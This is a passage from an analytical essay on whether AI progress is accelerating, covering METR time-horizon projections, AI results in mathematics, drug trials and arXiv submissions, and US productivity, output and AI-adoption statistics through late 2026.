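His argument relies on what Anthropic had reason to do, which is weaker evidence than a record of what it did. Even if he is right, AI is still the reason the extra chips were worth buying. But the distinction matters for future progress, because a laboratory can quickly move chips from other uses to experiments only until it runs out of chips to move. After that, the computing power for experiments can grow no faster than the laboratory's total supply, and a feedback loop that needs both chips and AI researchers would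 slow down even if the AI researchers kept getting better.

### What the faster rate could be

The recent acceleration may be a one-time gain. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI ability accelerated when reasoning models arrived. The fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, improved at a steady rate. Developers hadn't trained their models for those conditions, so the acceleration may have been limited to what they did train for. *METR Time Horizons* expected the acceleration to fade in 2026 or 2027. Companies could increase spending on this kind of training very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but once it is a large part, that spending can grow only as fast as the budgets do. METR's figures had not shown a slowdown by November 2026.

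If it doesn't appear, growth could settle into a faster exponential or keep accelerating hyperbolically. The next table starts from a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026. In the hyperbolic case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the horizon would become infinite in November 2029.

| Reading | Doubling times | Horizon in November 2027 | Horizon in November 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
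| One-off gain, then the old pace | 7 months | 89 hours | 290 hours |
| New exponential | 3.6 months | 270 hours | 2,700 hours |
| Hyperbola | 3.6, 3.2, 2.9 months … | 390 hours | 37,000 hours |

After one year, the exponential and hyperbolic projections differ by a factor of 1.4, far less than the uncertainty in any recent horizon estimate. A return to the old pace would be easier to detect but might still be missed. After two years, all three projections are far apart, but distinguishing them would require finding tasks that take a skilled person more than a year and timing people on them. METR is unlikely to manage this with its present method.

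Researchers could get an earlier answer from records of the inputs. If computing power is responsible, the losses of OpenAI's recent models should lie on the old curve when plotted against the computing power used for each model. If a feedback loop is responsible, the losses should fall below that curve by a growing margin. Repeating METR's experiment would also help. If each new model again made researchers 1.8 times as fast, and the time between models did not grow, the loop would be strengthening. Successive gains of 1.8, 1.4 and 1.2 would mean it was weakening. Companies would also have to publish how much computing power they spend on experiments, because otherwise Tadepalli's explanation and METR's will both fit the results.

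Industry-wide totals can be misleading evidence of acceleration. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing threefold to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of revenue rose, even if neither company's own growth did. An index of the best models can accelerate in the same way when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

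### If companies slow down on purpose

These tests assume that companies train and release models as fast as they can. Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks breaks that assumption. If a year contains 46 weeks of progress instead of 52, a doubling time of 3.6 months will appear to be 4.1 months, even though the technology hasn't changed. If smaller experiments continue during the delay, the next model may include several months of improvements at once, which would appear on the chart as a lull followed by a jump.

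Keeping models inside the company has a similar effect. Public scores would flatten while internal ones kept rising, so an outsider could mistake the company's caution for a natural limit on progress. Analysts can correct for this by dating each model from the end of its training, whether or not it is released, and by measuring progress against the computing power used as well as against time.

Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining losses partly so that companies could agree on shared safety measures, and they might decide to limit loss itself. Loss would then be a poorer guide to the underlying trend, since a flat loss could mean either that pretraining had stopped improving or that companies were obeying the limit. Developers could also stay within the limit and focus on later training. Mowshowitz credits later training with almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, when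 the loss barely moved.

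## Whether faster AI progress has reached science and the economy

Outside the AI companies, the effects of faster AI progress are very uneven. In 2026 AI settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. US labour productivity (output per hour worked) rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter, close to its average since 1947.

### Mathematics moved first

In his October lecture to the IMF, Clark said AI had contributed to solutions of the Navier–Stokes problem, the Jacobian conjecture and several questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

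By July a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to send each point in space to another point. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this number is the same everywhere and isn't zero, other polynomials can undo the map, so no two points ever land in the same place. Anyone can check a counterexample by computing the determinant and finding two points that land together. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that this check is extremely quick, but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the counterexample.

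On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the answers to hard problems. One such problem is dividing the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number. The proof implies that no fast method can guarantee 88%, unless fast methods exist for a huge class of problems that most computer scientists think have none. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. That counts against the idea that AI can only recombine published methods.

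The Riemann hypothesis, proved in November, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. Mathematicians had already proved many theorems by assuming the hypothesis was true, and all of these now hold without that assumption.

Mathematics moved first largely because computers can check proofs quickly. OpenAI released its October proof with a version for Lean, a program that verifies every logical step. If an AI finds a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts, an expert who needs a week per attempt would take 19 years to check them all, while a computer that needs a minute per attempt would take 17 hours. Such an AI is therefore nearly useless if experts have to check its work, but very valuable if a computer can. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians meant, but only once for all 1,000 attempts.

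Mathematicians also don't need a laboratory, and their proofs don't depend on firms reorganising. Most of the speed limits in Narayanan's table therefore don't apply to mathematics, but this also makes it a poor guide to the economy. The Unique Games proof, for example, mostly shows which methods programmers should stop looking for, and it doesn't immediately raise anyone's output.

### Drug development

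The AI-designed drugs that Clark mentioned still have to get through trials. Researchers first test a new drug for safety in a small group, then test whether it works in larger groups. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes at least five years, however quickly the drug was designed.

If drug approval takes the seven to eight years that Amodei cites, extra candidates that entered the process at the end of 2026 would reach patients around 2034. A shortage of AI-designed medicines before then would not be evidence that AI is bad at designing them.

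The success rate in trials would be a better early sign. Suppose one in ten drug candidates is approved. If AI raised that to two in ten, trials using the same hospitals and patients would yield twice as many new drugs, even if each still took eight years. Finding candidates faster would help much less once every trial place was full. Results from the middle stage of testing usually come years before approval, so an improvement in the drugs now entering trials could be visible by about 2030.

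### More papers

The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before journal publication, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, roughly double the monthly number two years earlier. From 1 October, it limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its notice, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the limit a stopgap in response to AI and said moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, Times Higher Education reported. With the limit in place, that total required at least 21,000 submitters, so it did not come from a few people posting dozens of papers each.

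Measured by paper count, these fields have become twice as productive since 2024, but that count gives a minor paper the same weight as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A list of famous solved problems includes only problems that people had already chosen and stated precisely. Mathematics has clearly sped up, but neither measure can show how much science as a whole has sped up.

### Output and productivity

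American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is the growth that a full year at the same pace would bring, so output rose by about 1.1% during the quarter. One good quarter means little because growth varies widely from quarter to quarter. Brown's chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) shows rates between 0.1% and 4.3% since the start of 2025. The average since 1947 is 3.1%, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026).

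Labour productivity rose 2.4% over the full year, revised up from the 2.1% reported in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It rose faster in the third quarter, at an annual rate of 4.9%, according to the bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That was the fastest rate since the third quarter of 2020, when the pandemic was distorting the figures. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019.

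Productivity growth in some parts of the economy was very different from the average. Over the year, productivity rose by 5.0% in companies outside finance but fell by 0.1% in manufacturing. Someone could cite the 5.0% as evidence of an AI boom, but such a wide gap between a broad measure and a narrower one is also a reason for caution.

Even 5% growth would be far below what economists call explosive. *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate between Clancy and Besiroglu about advanced AI, defines explosive growth as ten times the past century's rate, or about 20% a year, for at least a decade. Besiroglu saw a 65% chance of such growth once AI automates the vast majority of human tasks, while Clancy saw a 10–20% chance.

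| | Growth a year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| US productivity, 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 47 years |
| US productivity since the end of 2019 | 2.3% | 30 years |
| US productivity, 1995–2004 | almost 3% | about 24 years |
| Moll and Imas's baseline for output | 4–5% | about 16 years |
| Explosive growth in output | 20% | under 4 years |

American working hours have grown by only 0.4% a year since 2019, so productivity and output have risen at similar rates. Both rates are still compatible with Karpathy's forecast of about 2% growth.

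### What the data centres add

AI can raise output through companies' spending on building data centres and through people using AI to produce more. The spending is much easier to see.

The economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that spending on data centres and their equipment is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of American output. About half of that, 1.3% of output, is above the 2015–2022 trend. Yet he estimates that this extra spending has raised output by only about 0.3%.

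Imports account for almost all of the difference. If an American company buys $100 million of servers from Taiwan, statisticians add $100 million to investment and subtract $100 million for imports, so American output doesn't change. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending goes on imports, which leaves a quarter of 1.3%, or about 0.3%. He got much the same result from the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. Share prices also rose with the boom, which makes people richer and more willing to spend. Including this effect brings the total to 0.6%. That total built up from mid-2024, so it comes to about a quarter of a percentage point a year.

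According to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the contributions of AI-related investment and imports nearly cancelled out in the third quarter. The boom also puts upward pressure on interest rates, which discourages other investment. Furman finds that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8% of output in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

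His estimate leaves out any gain from using AI. Building a data centre adds to output even if nobody finds much use for it afterwards. The railway and telecom booms also raised output through construction, so the spending alone is not evidence of a singularity.

### How widely people use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI in any part of their work. The share that said yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% at the start of November 2026, according to the table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. That is more than firms had expected. Between December and May, 20–23% expected to be using AI within six months, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

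Two changes in the survey's wording make AI use harder to track over time. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, explains that until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", so earlier figures are much lower and not comparable with later ones. In October 2026, after an executive order, it began asking about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called AI. The share reporting use fell from 24.6% to 24.2% and then rose again, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

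Large firms are more likely to use AI. In Willison's chart, 40.7% of businesses with 250 or more employees use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI last winter, but those firms employed 32% of workers. Most of them used it narrowly, with 57% using it in three or fewer business functions, such as sales.

Surveys of managers find higher rates of AI use, but not larger effects. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, but for only about an hour and a half a week. In *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze,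 Edwards and colleagues, 2026), American executives did report productivity gains, though the measured gains were smaller than the ones they perceived.

*Mind the Gap*, by Bick, Blandin and colleagues, found that AI use is much lower in Europe than in the United States and varies widely between European countries. Part of the difference comes from the mix of workers and firms. Use also depends on how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage them to try AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, since the same models are on sale in most of these countries.

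### Hours saved

Surveys of workers come closest to measuring what AI adds to productivity. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed American adults had used generative AI for work in the past week. They used it in 6.3% of all working hours and saved 2.2% of hours, up from 1.6% in the third quarter of 2024.

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming get the last figure by asking people who used AI how many extra hours the same work would have taken without it, and counting everyone else as saving nothing. If workers put the saved time to equally good use, output per hour is now about 2.2% higher than it would be without generative AI. The saving has grown by a third to a half of a percentage point a year, depending on which quarters one compares, which is roughly what it would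 add to annual productivity growth.

People may overestimate the time they save, or not use it for work. But the survey can also understate large gains, because its highest option is "more than 4" hours saved. A programmer whose agents do 40 hours of work a week gives the same answer as one who saves five.

Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues gave a similar estimate. They expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over three years, or about half a point a year. Georgieva also forecast that AI would add half a point to world growth. These three estimates are rough and measure different things, but all are far below the roughly 18 points that explosive growth would require on top of today's rate.

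### Whether AI caused the recent pickup

Productivity has been growing faster since about the middle of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. In an article for EIG, the economist Chad Syverson says this timing suggests that AI was not the only initial cause. Investment in AI was still small then, and American workers had been changing jobs and starting businesses at an unusual rate since the pandemic. He doesn't rule out that AI is contributing now. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also think that the pickup mostly predates generative AI and that AI has had little effect on total productivity so far.

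If AI were responsible, productivity should have risen most in the industries that use it heavily. Syverson finds such a link, but it is weak enough to be due to chance. Retail weakens the link because shops became much more productive while using little AI. Without retail, the link is more than twice as strong, though he warns against dropping an industry because it doesn't fit. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Cakir Melek and Miller, 2026), from the Kansas City Fed, likewise finds that industries with more AI grew faster, but that AI use explained little of the overall change, most of which came from a few industries.

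Alex Imas, Moll's co-author, reads the figures more favourably. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, he explains that he had thought gains from AI were not yet visible in national statistics, but changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision. Judging by the hours-saved figures, he could be right about a gain of a few tenths of a percentage point, but an effect that small is hard to detect in data that statisticians revise by as much.

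### What output statistics leave out

Official productivity figures could be too low while firms are learning to use AI, a pattern Syverson calls the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm with 100 employees takes five of them off their usual jobs to redesign its work around AI. Its sales fall by about 5%, so its measured productivity falls too. The five have produced a better way of working, but statisticians don't count it as output, although they would have counted a new office. Years later the redesigned firm produces more, and statisticians attribute the whole gain to productivity, although part of it is a return on the earlier work.

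Syverson and his co-authors found that with other technologies the undercounting could last well over a decade and reach a double-digit percentage in total, or roughly one percentage point a year. Undercounting on that scale could hide most of AI's present contribution, but it could hardly hide explosive growth. For it to hide ten percentage points of growth in one year, firms would have to increase their uncounted work that year by a tenth of national output, yet most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

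Falling prices can also make output look smaller than it is. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) points out that for many services, statisticians infer output from revenue. If AI lets a law firm write the same contracts for half the price, its revenue from them halves. Unless the price index fully reflects the cut, the firm will seem to have produced less.

Research is an extreme case because national accounts generally value it at cost. A proof that an AI finds in a week therefore adds less to measured output than a department's ten-year failed attempt. Output statistics can't show that 2026 was an extraordinary year for mathematics.

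### Which figures would tell the two readings apart

Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow growth because organisations need years to change. But growth could also be slow shortly before a sharp rise. If the share of hours saved doubled every year from 2.2% in mid-2026, it would reach 4.4% in 2027, 8.8% in 2028 and 17.6% in 2029. This would add about two percentage points to productivity growth in the first year, which people might attribute to a strong economy, then about four in the second and eight in the third.

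Besiroglu thinks weak links could cause such a delay, followed by a spurt of growth once AI can do the last few tasks. Clancy replies that people have automated work for a century without a spurt. In a simple model he describes, machines take over 1% of research tasks each year, the freed researchers move to other tasks, and each remaining task needs 1% more work than the year before. The two effects cancel, and growth stays at 2% indefinitely. Growth rises only if automation speeds up or becomes complete, so the pace of automation matters more than how much work machines already do.

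So far that pace looks moderate. In the year to the first quarter of 2026, the share of hours saved rose by a third, a rate that would double it about every two and a half years. In mid-2028 the share will be just under 4% if it keeps growing by a third a year, or just over 3% if it rises by half a percentage point a year. The table uses these projections, along with thresholds for productivity growth based on past booms, when growth never stayed much above 3% a year for long.

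| Measure | Latest figure | Would favour organisations setting the pace | Would favour a sharp rise | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US working hours saved by AI | 2.2% | 3–4% | 9% or more | Mid-2028 |
| Yearly growth in US labour productivity | 2.4% | Under 3% | Over 5% for two years in a row | End of 2029 |
| Productivity gap between industries most and least exposed to AI | Little change in trend | Little change, or slow widening | Rapid widening | End of 2028 |

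Soto and colleagues suggest watching the gap between industries, because a strong economy would boost most of them, while AI should boost office-based industries well before construction. The survey would need more answer options above four hours to capture the largest gains in the share of hours saved. Productivity growth of 3–5% would fit Moll and Imas's forecast better than either interpretation in the table.

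An explosion in economic growth would be easy to recognise. If output grew by 20% a year, it would rise by 4.7% in a single quarter, over four times as much as in the strong third quarter of 2026. But a rise in annual growth from 2% to 3% could take several years to confirm.

Slow growth would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view only if AI kept improving in the meantime and firms could buy the better models. If AI stalls in 2027, or developers keep their strongest models to themselves, a simpler explanation for slow growth in 2029 will be that firms had no better models to use.
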